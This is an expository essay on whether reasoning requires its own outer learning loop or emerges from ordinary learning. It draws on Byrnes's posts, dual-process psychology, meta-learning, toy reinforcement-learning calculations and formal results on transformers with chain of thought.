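# Does reasoning need its own learning process, or does ordinary learning produce it?

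## The question and what "a separate outer loop" can mean

Reasoning is the process of reaching a conclusion through intermediate steps, each of which uses the results of earlier ones. Researchers in artificial intelligence and cognitive science disagree about how a brain or a machine acquires this ability. Some think the process that teaches a system to recognise faces or play a game can also teach it to reason. Others think reasoning also requires a higher-level learning process that shapes or supervises the ordinary one.

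Steven Byrnes's 2021 post *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* presents both views. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI that can learn and do whatever a person can. Byrnes thought that people would write the learning algorithm by hand, as they had written the well-known ones before it, and then let it learn. He was arguing against the expectation that an automated search would find AGI the way evolution found the human brain. One objection he considers is that reasoning is special: where could the capacity come from, "if not a separate outer-loop learning algorithm"? Byrnes answers that he doesn't think reasoning is special, because reinforcement learning can teach a chain of reasoning in the way it teaches a sequence of actions.

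If the objection were right, a good hand-written learning algorithm would not be enough on its own and would need something else above it. But the exchange is only a few lines long, and neither side explains what a separate outer loop is. The phrase can mean at least four things, and the answer may depend on which one is meant.

### Learning algorithms and what they change

A learning algorithm is a rule that changes a system's stored parameters in response to data or reward. In an artificial neural network, the parameters are numbers, often billions of them, that set how strongly each unit acts on the next. The closest thing in a brain is the strength of the connections between neurons. Byrnes gives the example of a Pac-Man-playing program with two algorithms. One takes the pixels on the screen as input and outputs moves. The other, the learning algorithm, edits the first so that it tends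 to play better over time.

Most modern networks learn by gradient descent. The designers choose a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. For every parameter, the algorithm works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and then moves the parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. With θ for the parameters, L for the loss and α for the size of the step, one update is

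θ ← θ − α∇L(θ)

where ∇L(θ), the gradient, is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter. Training repeats this update a great many times.

A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, usually goes through more than one round of training. In the first, called pretraining, the network reads a huge amount of text and at each point predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The loss is high when the network gave a low probability to the token that came next. This objective has no explicit term for reasoning. The network that pretraining produces is called a base model.

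Reinforcement learning often follows. The system tries things, and the algorithm makes the choices that led to reward more probable. To train reasoning, developers commonly use problems with known answers. The model writes out a solution, a checker compares its final answer with the right one, and training reinforces the kinds of writing that tended to end in a correct answer. Byrnes's 2025 review *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* describes OpenAI's o1 model as probably trained this way. The developers hoped that good reasoning habits would carry over to problems outside the training set. They did to some extent on new problems in science and mathematics, though Byrnes had also heard that such models got slightly worse at poetry.

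A model's chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps it writes before its answer. These steps also serve as working memory, a short-term store for partial results. In most deployed language models the parameters stay fixed during use, so anything the model works out about the current problem is held only in the text so far and the network activity that this text produces. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares such a model to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but cannot form new long-term ones.

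People also rely on working memory, for instance when they carry a digit in mental arithmetic. Miconi (2021), in *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning*, defines a "cognitive" task as one in which the learner must store and manipulate unpredictable information each time the task comes up.

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. People use it when they notice that an approach isn't working, or decide to stop planning and act. It sits above ordinary thinking in a sense, but it doesn't have to learn anything.

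### Reasoning, recall and learning

In *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models* (2026), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant uses the example question "Did Aristotle own a coffee making machine?" Most people and most recent language models can answer it without needing to be taught about this specific case. Valiant presumes that both chain together rules they learned separately. For example, they might combine the facts that Aristotle lived in the fourth century BC, that coffee machines came some two thousand years later, and that nobody owns a thing that does not exist yet.

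But if a trivia site had once printed the question with its answer, a model trained on that site could produce the same "no" by recall, which means retrieving a stored answer without working anything out. We can't tell from the answer alone whether the model reasoned or recalled it, which complicates any experiment on a model whose training text covers much of the internet.

Learning, in the ordinary sense of the word, makes a lasting change to what a system has stored. Reasoning uses what is already stored to deal with the present case, and may leave no lasting change.

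Pinning reasoning down more exactly has proved hard. In *The Parameters of Educability* (2024) Valiant writes that no satisfactory definition of human reasoning is known, and proposes a general mechanism for chaining on which many different kinds of inference can run. Lawrence and Maasch (2026), in *Reasoning is a Learnable Rule-Based Process*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, do offer a definition. For them reasoning means selecting and applying sequences of rules to prior beliefs and current evidence, so as to arrive at principled changes of belief. At step t the reasoner has beliefs Bₜ, evidence Eₜ and a set of rules Rₜ. New evidence comes in, and then two kinds of rule apply:

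Bₜ₊₁ = rᴸ(Bₜ, Eₜ₊₁)

Rₜ₊₁ = rᴹ(Rₜ, Bₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁)

The "local" rule rᴸ changes the beliefs, and the "meta" rule rᴹ changes the rules themselves. Deduction in a fixed logic is the special case where no new evidence arrives and the rules never change.

The definition leaves open where the rules come from. A programmer can supply them, or the system can learn them from data, even while it is reasoning. An earlier version of the paper, *Beyond Reasoning Zombies* (2025), assigns the choice of the next rule and the decision to stop to the "reasoner", and counts only the application of the rules as reasoning. A system that chose its rules at random would still be reasoning validly, even if it achieved little. On this account, learning to reason involves both getting the rules and getting good at choosing among them. Learning to choose well comes close to metacognition.

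Lawrence and Maasch also require that a system apply its rules exactly. They call a system that writes reasoning-like text without doing this a "reasoning zombie", and they warn that a chain of thought may not reflect the process that produced the answer. Much experimental work on language models is looser and, as they complain, often treats correct answers as a stand-in for reasoning.

Their definition is broad in another direction, since it takes in a good deal of what everyone else calls learning. Consider a program that keeps a running estimate Q of the reward an action brings, with the rule

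Q ← Q + (1/t)(R − Q)

where R is the t-th reward. If the first two rewards were 2 and 4, the estimate stands at 3. A third reward of 9 moves it a third of the way from 3 to 9, which gives 5, the average of all three. Textbooks file this under reinforcement learning. But it is also a rule applied to a prior belief and fresh evidence, and Lawrence and Maasch accordingly list it among their examples of reasoning.

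*A Unified Model of Reasoning and Learning* (Pei Wang, 2021) draws no boundary between reasoning and learning. Wang's program, NARS, stores statements with a confidence between 0 and 1. From "a robin is a bird" and "Tweety is a robin", each with confidence 0.9, it concludes that Tweety is a bird, with confidence 0.81. It stores this conclusion in memory, where later steps can use it as a premise or revise it in light of contrary evidence. When the program later receives strong evidence that Tweety is not an animal, the resulting revisions slightly weaken even the statements it started from. Each step is reasoning in that it derives a conclusion from premises, and learning in that it changes what is in memory. NARS has no overall learning algorithm besides these steps.

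If minds in general worked like NARS, it would make little sense to ask whether reasoning needs its own learning process, because reasoning and learning would be the same process. The distinction is clearer for ordinary neural networks, because one can check whether the parameters changed.

### Three time scales

Jane Wang's 2020 review of how animals and machines learn to learn, *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence*, describes learning in nature as nested on three timescales. Evolution works across generations, an animal learns the general structure of its tasks within its lifetime, and adaptation within a single task is the fastest. For example, someone who has lived in several cities knows roughly how cities are laid out, and can use this to find a particular restaurant in a new city within an evening.

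In this picture, the slower process makes the faster one more efficient. For example, many animals have an innate tendency to form "place cells", neurons that fire mostly when the animal is in one particular spot. Experience then determines which cell goes with which spot.

In Byrnes's rough comparison of brains and machines, the human genome corresponds to the code that engineers write, learning within a lifetime to a training run, and an adult's thinking to running the trained program. His comparison leaves out evolution because engineers do the design work instead. For both brains and machines, then, one can separate the design of the learning machinery, the learning it does over a lifetime or a training run, and the thinking that goes into one problem.

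The match is worst at the fast end. A language model whose parameters are fixed after training learns during training and thinks during use, by different mechanisms, whereas people keep learning while they think. Byrnes holds that in humans there is no algorithmic difference between figuring something out while learning and figuring it out to solve a new problem, because in both cases the brain updates what it knows and builds on the result. Jane Wang makes a similar point about reinforcement learning, where the fastest kind of learning is hard to tell apart from working out what situation one is in. So when a person learns something halfway through a problem and uses it two minutes later, it isn't obvious which time scale that learning belongs to.

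### Why "inner" and "outer" change their reference

"Outer" is a relative word, like "parent". A process is outer to any process it adjusts, and it can itself be inner to a third process that adjusts it.

Byrnes's post shows the shift. Near the beginning, evolution is the outer algorithm and the brain's algorithm is the inner one. Later, when he discusses learning within a lifetime, the outer algorithm is the brain's innate learning algorithm, and the inner one is the knowledge, ideas and habits of thought that it builds up. The brain's way of learning is thus called inner at first and outer later, though it hasn't changed. Byrnes acknowledges the problem and remarks that the split is not very helpful for human learning anyway.

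Gradient descent moves about in the same way. In the Pac-Man example it is the outer algorithm, since it edits the player. But take meta-learning, which in machine learning means training a system so that it learns new tasks quickly. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) describes a version in which a network begins every task t with the same parameters θ and takes one step of gradient descent on that task:

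φₜ = θ − α∇Lₜ(θ)

This step is the inner loop. The outer loop searches for a starting point θ from which such steps lead to good performance across many tasks. The paper compares this search to how evolution fits organisms for the environments they will meet.

The ambiguity is clearer in Miconi's experiment, which has three nested loops. In the innermost, a small network sees two signals in succession, holds them in its activity and gives a response. In the middle loop, the network goes through 400 such trials of one task, and a reward signal changes the strengths of its connections after each trial. In the outermost loop, simulated evolution adjusts the starting connections, and how changeable each of them is, over 1,000 generations. Miconi points out that the middle loop corresponds to the outer loop in a typical meta-learning paper. "The outer loop" could therefore mean learning within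 a lifetime in one paper and evolution across generations in another, and a reader could easily confuse the two.

Other writers use "outer" differently. For Behrouz and colleagues, the outermost loop of a language model is its pretraining. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) describes an "RL outer loop" in which a model writes instructions for changing its own parameters, carries them out and is scored on the result. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a passage that Byrnes's 2025 review quotes, counts both natural selection and gradient descent as outer optimization loops. The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* extends the idea to business, treating bankruptcy as the slow outer process that keeps firms' faster internal planning in check. None of these uses is wrong, but because they differ, two people who agree completely about what happens in a brain or a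 computer can still give opposite answers to "does reasoning need an outer loop?"

### Four things a separate outer loop could be

None of these authors draws the four-way division that follows, and its labels are working names for sorting the evidence, not established terms.

A *design loop* is a search that produces the learning algorithm. Evolution was the design loop for the brain, and simulated evolution was the design loop for Miconi's small networks. Engineers usually design the learning algorithms for AI systems, sometimes using an automated search to tune a few settings, such as the size of the learning step. Byrnes does not count such tuning as real design, because people still wrote the algorithm and understand how it works.

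A *separate reasoning learner* would be a distinct learning mechanism inside the system, devoted to reasoning. Byrnes's own simplified list of the brain's learning mechanisms includes reinforcement learning in the basal ganglia, replay of past experience in the hippocampus, supervised learning in the amygdala, and more, but none reserved for reasoning. A separate reasoning learner would be one more mechanism on that list, for example in a hypothetical region that served only multi-step thought and had its own rule for changing connections.

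Among machines, the nearest case may be Soar, a long-running attempt at a general architecture for the mind. As Pei Wang describes it, Soar does its routine work by applying if-then rules and creates new rules through a mechanism called chunking. The example is imperfect because chunking is how Soar learns in general. It is a learner attached to a reasoner, with no second, ordinary learner beside it.

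A *second training stage* is further training of the same parameters with a new objective. The standard machine example is reinforcement learning after pretraining. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (Abdulsalam et al., 2026) describes the base model as a source of weak ingredients, which reinforcement learning then builds into reliable strategies. The closest human parallel is probably schooling. A teenager learns to write proofs with the same brain that earlier learned to talk, but under a new kind of correction. Valiant gives teaching a large role. He stresses methods of reasoning that individuals discovered and others then spread, and he thinks the Age of Reason did not come from any advance in humanity's general capacity to reason.

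*Run-time control* is a process that directs thinking while it happens. Jane Wang reports a proposal that parts of the prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex act as a "meta-controller". It would select between habits built up by past reward and choices based on a model of what will happen next. In Pei Wang's NARS, each task and belief has a priority. These priorities determine what the program works on next, and they change with experience. A fixed rule such as "stop after a thousand steps" would also be run-time control, even though it would never learn.

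Evidence for one of the four may not be evidence for another. Evolution built the machinery people use to learn to reason, but this doesn't imply a separate learning algorithm for reasoning, since evolution also built the machinery they use to learn to whistle. Byrnes denies that reasoning is special and writes in the same post that evolution designed the brain's algorithm from scratch, and the two claims are compatible. Miconi's networks learned poorly before simulated evolution and learned well afterward, even on a task that was not used during evolution. That is good evidence that a design loop mattered for those networks, but it cannot support a separate reasoning learner, because each network had a single rule for changing its connections during its lifetime and used that rule for every task.

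People are most likely to misunderstand each other when they discuss reinforcement learning after pretraining. If it greatly improves a model's reasoning, that supports the need for a separate outer loop in the sense of a second training stage, but not in the sense of a separate reasoning learner, because gradient descent is still changing the same parameters and only the objective is new. Whether a new objective is enough to make a process "separate" is partly a matter of definition, but experiments can address what the new stage adds and whether the base model could already do it.

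Evidence of run-time control is also easy to misread. A brain region that controls when planning stops would show that something supervises thinking, but not how the region came to do it well. Ordinary learning might have trained it, or evolution might have fixed its settings in advance. If a search of the brain found no learning mechanism reserved for reasoning, that would weaken the case for a separate reasoning learner, but it wouldn't rule out a controller trained by ordinary learning.

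## The argument that reasoning is learned like any sequence of actions

Byrnes's 2021 post doesn't set out the premises of the objection that reasoning is special, or those of his reply. Spelled out, the objection might run like this:

1. People can reason their way through problems unlike any they have met before.
2. Ordinary learning leaves habits and associations behind, and these help only in situations like the ones that formed them.
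3. So ordinary learning can't be the whole source of the ability to reason, and something else must have installed it.

In *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, the writer Kaj Sotala discusses a puzzle that shows the appeal of this. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Nearly everyone who hasn't heard the puzzle first thinks of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05. Association supplies the wrong answer, and some other process has to check it and work out the right one. If ordinary learning could produce only associations, it would be hard to explain where that other process came from.

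The reply needs four premises:

1. Each step in a chain of reasoning is an operation that ordinary learning can teach.
2. Working memory holds the result of one step for use in the next.
3. Choosing the next step is an action, like choosing a move in Pac-Man.
4. Reinforcement learning can teach a system which actions to choose.

If these hold, ordinary learning can help with unfamiliar problems, because the parts it teaches can combine in new ways. For example, hardly anyone has memorised the products of all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, but someone who knows the times table, place value and addition can work out any of them.

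Byrnes relies on Sotala's essay for the idea that working memory links ordinary steps together. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he adds his own claim that reinforcement learning can teach the whole chain.

### Slow thinking from fast parts

Sotala starts from the distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking, which psychologists have drawn in many versions. Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* made it famous as System 1 and System 2. The psychologist Keith Stanovich coined those names but later dropped them because they suggest that the brain contains exactly two systems. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) use the terms Type 1 and Type 2 processing instead.

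Evans and Stanovich also narrow the definition. Earlier authors used long lists of paired traits, such as unconscious and conscious or associative and rule-based. Evans and Stanovich agree with critics that these traits don't reliably go together, and they treat most of them as correlates rather than defining features. They define Type 2 processing as thinking that requires working memory and involves "cognitive decoupling", which means working on a copy of a mental representation while leaving the original unchanged. In Sotala's example, someone can imagine knocking an apple out of a tree with a stone without coming to believe that it has fallen. Type 1 processing doesn't need working memory and runs by itself once something triggers it.

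Nothing in this definition mentions learning. It concerns the resources a thought uses while it is going on.

Sotala draws a consequence that, as he notes, Evans and Stanovich don't state: Type 2 processing consists largely of Type 1 operations. Kahneman had used 2 + 2 as an example of fast thinking and 17 × 24 as an example of slow thinking. Sotala observes that 10 × 24 = 240, which is one step in the harder problem, comes to mind about as automatically as 2 + 2 = 4. The rest can go the same way:

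17 × 24 = (10 × 24) + (7 × 24) = 240 + 168 = 408

Anyone multiplying 17 × 24 in their head has to remember the original problem while working out 10 × 24, or they won't know that 7 × 24 remains. Then they have to remember 240 while they work out that 7 × 24 is 168. Many people don't know 7 × 24 by heart and will split it again, into 7 × 20 = 140 and 7 × 4 = 28. People stop splitting when they reach steps they can do directly. Which steps those are depends on practice, so one person may need three operations where another needs five.

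Arithmetic could be an unusually favourable case, so Sotala goes through the first ten examples of effortful thinking in Kahneman's book. For instance, a person counting the letter *a* on a page uses a Type 1 comparison to spot each *a* and adds one to a count held in working memory. To walk faster than usual, a person keeps comparing the current pace with the intended one. These breakdowns make the account plausible but don't test it. They rest on introspection, and Sotala is openly unsure about some of them, such as the one for searching one's memory to identify a strange sound.

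Experiments provide evidence that the two types differ. Evans and Stanovich describe experiments in which people judged whether a conclusion followed from its premises. One argument was that no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. It is invalid, but its conclusion is easy to believe, and people accepted it 71% of the time. Another argument had the same form but concluded that some millionaires are not rich people, and people accepted it only 10% of the time. When researchers in later experiments hurried people or gave them something else to hold in working memory, belief influenced their answers more and logic influenced them less. If these conditions had only made the task harder, people should have guessed more, which would have weakened both influences.

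That is decent evidence that logical judgement depends on working memory in a way that judging by belief does not. But Sotala's account predicts the same result, since a chain of reasoning steps that runs through working memory should break when something else fills it. Evans and Stanovich make the stronger claim that the two types of thinking engage distinct cognitive and neurological systems. Even if they are right, distinct systems can learn by the same rule, as different parts of an artificial neural network do under gradient descent.

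Other psychologists, including Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer, argue that there is only one type of process, because intuition and deliberation both follow rules. Evans and Stanovich answer that two different mechanisms could both follow rules. In their model, Type 1 processing produces a default answer and Type 2 processing may or may not intervene. Kruglanski replies in *Only One?* (2013) that this model looks much like the single-process theory they reject. Resolving this dispute would not settle how people learn to reason, because both sides are describing what happens during a task.

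People with high cognitive capacity tend to do better on reasoning problems, and the usual explanation is that they are better at Type 2 processing. But when Thompson (2018) asked such people to judge by their beliefs, statistical information interfered with their judgments, which suggests that probabilities came to mind more readily than stereotypes did. Part of their advantage may therefore lie in Type 1 processing. They may have practised statistical thinking until it became automatic, which would fit the reply, but the finding doesn't show how they came to think this way.

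Chatbots offer a rough parallel. Antikythera's *Generality* compares a chatbot's immediate answers to System 1 and its chain-of-thought answers to System 2. Without a chain of thought, chatbots tend to use the same kinds of mental shortcuts as people. The same network, with the same parameters, can produce both kinds of answer, so at least in this case slow reasoning doesn't need a separate network.

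### What one reward changes

Sotala's account covers the steps and the memory that links them. The rest of the reply is that reward can teach a learner which step to take. A small example shows how, using a policy gradient, a rule that makes rewarded choices more likely.

Suppose a learner faces 17 × 24 and has two options, "decompose" and "guess". It stores a number for each, called a preference, and converts the preferences into probabilities:

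P(decompose) = e^h(decompose) / (e^h(decompose) + e^h(guess))

Here h is the preference and e is about 2.718. If both preferences are 0, each option has probability 0.5. The learner picks one and receives a reward R. It then changes both preferences, where α is the learning rate and P is each option's probability before the change:

chosen option: h ← h + αR(1 − P)

other option: h ← h − αRP

Suppose the learning rate is 0.5, and the learner decomposes the problem, gets 408 and receives a reward of 1. The preference for decomposing becomes 0 + 0.5 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, and the preference for guessing becomes 0 − 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = −0.25. The probability of decomposing rises from 0.5 to about 0.62. A second success would raise it to about 0.71.

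Nothing in this rule is specific to thinking. Renaming "decompose" and "guess" to "turn left" and "turn right" would not change the numbers. In this sense, reinforcement learning can treat a chain of reasoning like a sequence of actions.

The rule extends to longer chains. The probability of a whole chain is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the logarithm of that probability is a sum with one term per step. The policy gradient follows the slope of this sum, so a single reward at the end adjusts every choice in the chain, including the useless ones. A learner that doodled between finding 240 and finding 168 would become a little more likely to doodle if it was rewarded at the end. Over many attempts, learning should favor the useful steps because they appear more often in successes than in failures, but this can take a long time when chains are long.

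Brains may get guidance before they reach a final answer. In Byrnes's picture of the brain, learned circuits grade each thought as it arises, and the grade determines whether the thought persists and leads to others or is replaced.

The toy learner has a more serious limitation. If it stored separate preferences for every problem, success on 17 × 24 would teach it nothing about 36 × 52, and the objection would be right about it. For learning to transfer, the preferences have to depend on something the two problems share, such as both involving two-digit numbers. A neural network can do this because it uses the same parameters for every problem. How far its learning transfers depends on which problems it treats as alike, and the policy-gradient rule alone doesn't determine that, so the objection keeps some force. It is fairly easy to show that learned steps can combine, but it takes experiments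 to find out whether a learner will pick the right combination on a problem that looks quite different from the old ones.

### Where the first success comes from

The update rule multiplies every change by the reward, R, so a learner that never succeeds gets a reward of 0 each time and doesn't learn. Suppose a proof requires ten correct choices in a row, with ten options at each point. A learner choosing at random would find the proof about once in ten billion attempts. But if earlier learning gives each correct choice a probability of 0.8, the learner will succeed about 11% of the time, which is often enough for it to improve through reward.

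For the reply to work, decent first attempts must come from something other than reward for complete solutions. One possibility is to start with problems short enough to solve by chance, then lengthen them. Another is for the learner to practice predicting how many worked solutions continue, so that it can produce plausible steps before anyone rewards it for a correct answer. Teachers can also help people make their first attempts. All of these fit within ordinary learning as long as they use the same learning algorithm.

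Byrnes touches on this in the 2021 post while answering a different objection, about why evolution took so long to produce a technological civilisation. He says an algorithm can be capable of general intelligence without reaching it, because much depends on its surroundings, including a culture full of ideas. Early humans had no reason to start sharing ideas without listeners, or to start listening before anyone shared. AI developers don't have that problem because the ideas already exist.

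*System 2 reasoning (and a word about mindwandering)*, a post on the Brains blog, describes how a person can reason with ideas from the culture. In its example, Jane has to decide which of four cards to turn over to test a rule of the form "if P then Q". Like most people, she first thinks that the P card is enough. Then she pauses and remembers a phrase from a logic course about looking for a case where the first part is true and the second part is false. She turns over the P card and the not-Q card, which is correct. She may never have put these thoughts together before, but she had learned the crucial one in class. The post uses Stanovich's term "mindware" for such learned norms and procedures, and notes that people can also pick up bad mindware, such as consulting the entrails of a chicken.

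This explains where Jane got the method, but not how somebody first worked out the logic. A defender of the reply can say that discoverers also started from what their culture had taught them and only had to go a little further, so their chances of success were much better than one in ten billion. That seems plausible for many discoveries, but it is harder to judge for the largest advances, where nobody knows how many small steps led to them.

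### Choosing the next step

Sotala grants that some components may exist specifically for Type 2 processing: the stores of working memory, systems that manipulate their contents, and perhaps a component that holds rules for what to do next. An opponent could argue that if reasoning depends on a special component to select its steps, it may differ from other learned sequences of actions.

Sotala answers that the rules mostly determine which Type 1 process to trigger, and could do little without those processes. In his example, people asked how popular a president will be in six months tend to answer the easier question of how popular the president is now. Someone who knows about this tendency can learn a rule to replace their first answer with one from a better procedure whenever they notice such a question. This works only if a Type 1 process recognises the situation and the person has already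 learned the rule and knows a better procedure. Sotala thinks that learning the rule also involves Type 1 evaluations, for example of how rewarding it would be. He adds that people could just as well learn a terrible rule, such as replacing 4 with 5 whenever they think of 2 + 2. That would be odd if an innate faculty for valid reasoning supplied the rules.

The post about Jane describes a similar mechanism, which selects her next thought without her having to reason about which one to have. While she pauses, several memories become active. Her attentional system evaluates how relevant they are to her goals, and they compete for a place in working memory. The memory that is selected becomes her next thought and activates further memories.

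At some point, a step of reasoning has to be selected without reasoning. If choosing each step required a chain of reasoning, that chain would have steps too, and each of those would need its own chain before it could start. In a 2012 passage that Sotala quotes, Evans compares Type 2 systems to ad hoc committees that form for one problem and then disband, and holds that a rapid, preconscious process must assemble them. This fits the reply, though a preconscious process could as easily be innate as learned.

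Stanovich's model has three levels. The "autonomous mind" produces fast default responses. The "algorithmic mind" can suppress them and keep imagined situations separate from real ones. Above both, the "reflective mind" holds a person's goals and thinking dispositions, such as the tendency to gather information before deciding, and it starts the override of a default response. Evans and Stanovich explain that the levels form a hierarchy of control and are not separate systems. The reflective mind is therefore a form of run-time control. The model doesn't give it a learning rule of its own, even though it sounds like the higher supervisor that the objection calls for.

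There is also some reason to think that learning shapes this supervision. Evans and Stanovich say that styles of deliberate thinking can vary with culture, and they connect this with differences psychologists have observed between Eastern and Western reasoners. People presumably learn these differences during their lives. So although the selector of steps has a special job, it may well learn that job in the ordinary way. None of these accounts includes an experiment showing this.

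### Working memory and the regress

Another possible objection is that relying on built-in working memory concedes the point, because learning didn't produce that memory. This is partly right. A learner that couldn't store 10 × 24 = 240 while it worked out 7 × 24 couldn't calculate 17 × 24 by adding partial products, however good its learning algorithm was. The claim that ordinary learning is enough therefore has to be limited to systems with a suitable architecture, which evolution or engineering has to supply.

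But working memory is a place to store intermediate results, not a learning algorithm. Giving a student a sheet of paper changes which methods they can learn without giving them a second way of learning. People also use working memory for more than reasoning. Kahneman's examples of effortful thinking include telling someone a phone number and following one voice in a noisy room. Evans (2008), in *Dual-Processing Accounts of Reasoning, Judgment, and Social Cognition*, remarks that sceptics may think all the dual-process theories share only one firm foundation, that there is one conscious working memory system "and everything else". If those sceptics are right, a general-purpose store accounts for most of what sets reasoning apart, and the remaining question is how people learn to use it.

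The objection also leaves unexplained where the higher learning process got the ability to install reasoning, which ordinary learning supposedly can't produce. If that process is an ordinary learner, then ordinary learning can produce reasoning after all, if only indirectly. If it is instead special in the way that reasoning supposedly is, then another process has to install it, and the same problem arises for that process.

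Evolution ends the regress, because natural selection can build reasoners without doing any reasoning. This defeats the most sweeping version of the objection, that only something special can give rise to reasoning, but it doesn't show that ordinary learning produces reasoning. Evolution might have built a dedicated reasoning learner into the brain, which would also end the regress.

In the 2021 post, Byrnes discusses a similar regress in engineering. People use learning algorithms to produce image classifiers because writing a classifier by hand is hopeless. This raises the question of why they don't also use a learning algorithm to produce the learning algorithm, and another to produce that one. Byrnes answers that automated design works best for programs that take little computation to run and are extremely complicated. An image classifier meets both conditions, since it can run thousands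 of times a second and has to capture details such as the shapes and colours of trucks. A learning algorithm is a poor candidate because it may take weeks to run on a supercomputer and rests on a few simple principles, such as that things are often composed of other things.

This is a good reason for engineers to stop after one level, provided the learning algorithms they need are simple enough to write by hand. We can't infer from it what happened in the brain's history, because evolution ran the resource-intensive search anyway.

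### Reason as an evolved faculty

Many psychologists have thought that evolution produced a special capacity for reasoning. According to Evans's 2008 review, dual-process theorists often claimed that System 2 evolved late, that only humans have it, and that it is linked to language and to thinking about hypothetical situations. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber have proposed that reason evolved so that people could produce and evaluate arguments in exchanges with others.

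The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby went further and argued that the mind consists mostly or entirely of modules, each specialised for one kind of problem, even in higher-order reasoning. They thought a general-purpose system couldn't have evolved, and that more specialised rivals would easily have outcompeted it. Their view is as much a problem for the objection as for Byrnes. If they were right, the brain would have neither a single general learning algorithm that could produce reasoning nor a general faculty of reasoning.

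The claim that only humans have System 2 has not held up well. Evans cites evidence that many animals, including rodents, have a higher-order form of control as well as direct responses to stimuli. Chimpanzees seem to have a rudimentary understanding of other minds. He concludes that System 2 is better described as "uniquely developed, rather than uniquely present" in modern humans, and considers this more plausible in evolutionary terms. This view also makes the reply easier to believe, since improving existing working memory and control would be a smaller change than adding a new kind of learner.

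Evans reports that dual-process theorists strongly attacked the idea of modules. Its defenders have since acknowledged how distinctive human higher cognition is, and some have relaxed the criteria for what counts as a module. These changes make the hypothesis more credible but also a weaker objection to the argument that reasoning is learned, because a module in the looser sense might get much of its content from learning.

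Memory may provide the best precedent for a separate learning process for reasoning. Evans quotes David Sherry and Daniel Schacter, who argued in 1987 that one memory system gradually builds habits and skills while another stores a particular event after a single experience. Evolution does seem to have produced more than one learning mechanism where a single one would do both jobs badly. So a separate process for reasoning isn't far-fetched, and the claim that the whole brain uses one learning rule has a problem. But these two systems differ in how quickly and how specifically they learn, and neither is specialized for reasoning. Reasoning presumably uses both, since multiplying 17 by 24 takes practised skills as well as a memory of what the problem was.

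Evolution could also have made reasoning easier to learn without providing a ready-made faculty or a separate learning algorithm. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone speculates that much of what evolution built into the brain may be loss functions, or measures of error. Different areas might have different loss functions, which switch on at different stages of development and together make up a curriculum. Some of these might favour habits that are useful for reasoning.

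### Byrnes's view in 2025 and 2026

Byrnes holds to the position behind his 2021 reply in his recent writing. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2026) describes the "secret sauce" of human intelligence as one big, fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex. He makes no exception for reasoning in this passage, which he carried over from the previous year's review with minor updates.

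In *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!*, which announces his 2026 revision of a long series of posts on the brain, he argues that the cortex learns from scratch, like a network whose parameters start out random. He contrasts this view with that of Cosmides, Tooby and others who believe in innate cognitive modules. He also rejects "evolutionary pretraining", the idea that the cortex starts life like a network that evolution has already trained to do useful things. He expects computational neuroscientists such as Randall O'Reilly to be largely on his side. He calls this a caricature of where the different groups stand, but it shows that the matter is still in dispute.

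Byrnes still gives evolution an important role. He thinks innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem supply the brain's reward function, and that all human desires come from it directly or indirectly. He describes the learning itself as a version of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet. "Model-based" means that the brain also learns how the world works and uses this knowledge to plan. The policy-gradient rule is much simpler. It illustrates how reward can teach a choice between mental steps, but Byrnes would not accept it as a description of how the brain learns.

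Byrnes also believes that the brain's algorithm is different from large language models and more powerful, and he attributes those models' abilities overwhelmingly to imitation. If ordinary training gives a language model the ability to reason, then reasoning doesn't always need a separate learner. But by his account, language models are too unlike brains to show whether the human brain has one.

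## Formal results on intermediate steps and on what prediction can teach

Byrnes's reply assumes that a learner with a working memory can carry out a long chain of steps, and that ordinary training can teach it to do so. Both assumptions can be studied mathematically for a given kind of network, by asking whether any setting of the parameters would solve a problem and then whether gradient descent would find such a setting. Finding out whether it would do so with the data that real systems get mostly requires experiments.

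### What a transformer can compute

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, and in each layer every position in the text can draw on information from earlier positions. The network makes one pass for each token it produces. A longer input adds positions to process in parallel, but it doesn't add layers. If a problem needs more sequential steps than the layers provide, the network has to write intermediate results as tokens and read them back as input.

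Suppose five cups stand in a row, and the input is a list of n instructions that each rearrange them. Where does every cup end up? Someone who notes the arrangement after each instruction only ever has to apply one instruction at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a transformer gains from writing such notes. The answer depends on how many it can write:

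| Steps before the answer, for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in the class TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve |
| About log n | Only problems in the class L, which a computer can solve with a memory of about log n bits |
| About n | Every problem that a finite-state machine can solve, and nothing beyond the "context-sensitive" languages |
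| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the class P, the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine can solve the cup puzzle, since it only has to remember which of 120 arrangements is current. So a transformer can solve a puzzle of any length n if it writes roughly n notes before answering. A transformer that answers immediately can't solve the puzzle at every length, unless two classes of problems that most complexity theorists believe to be different are the same.

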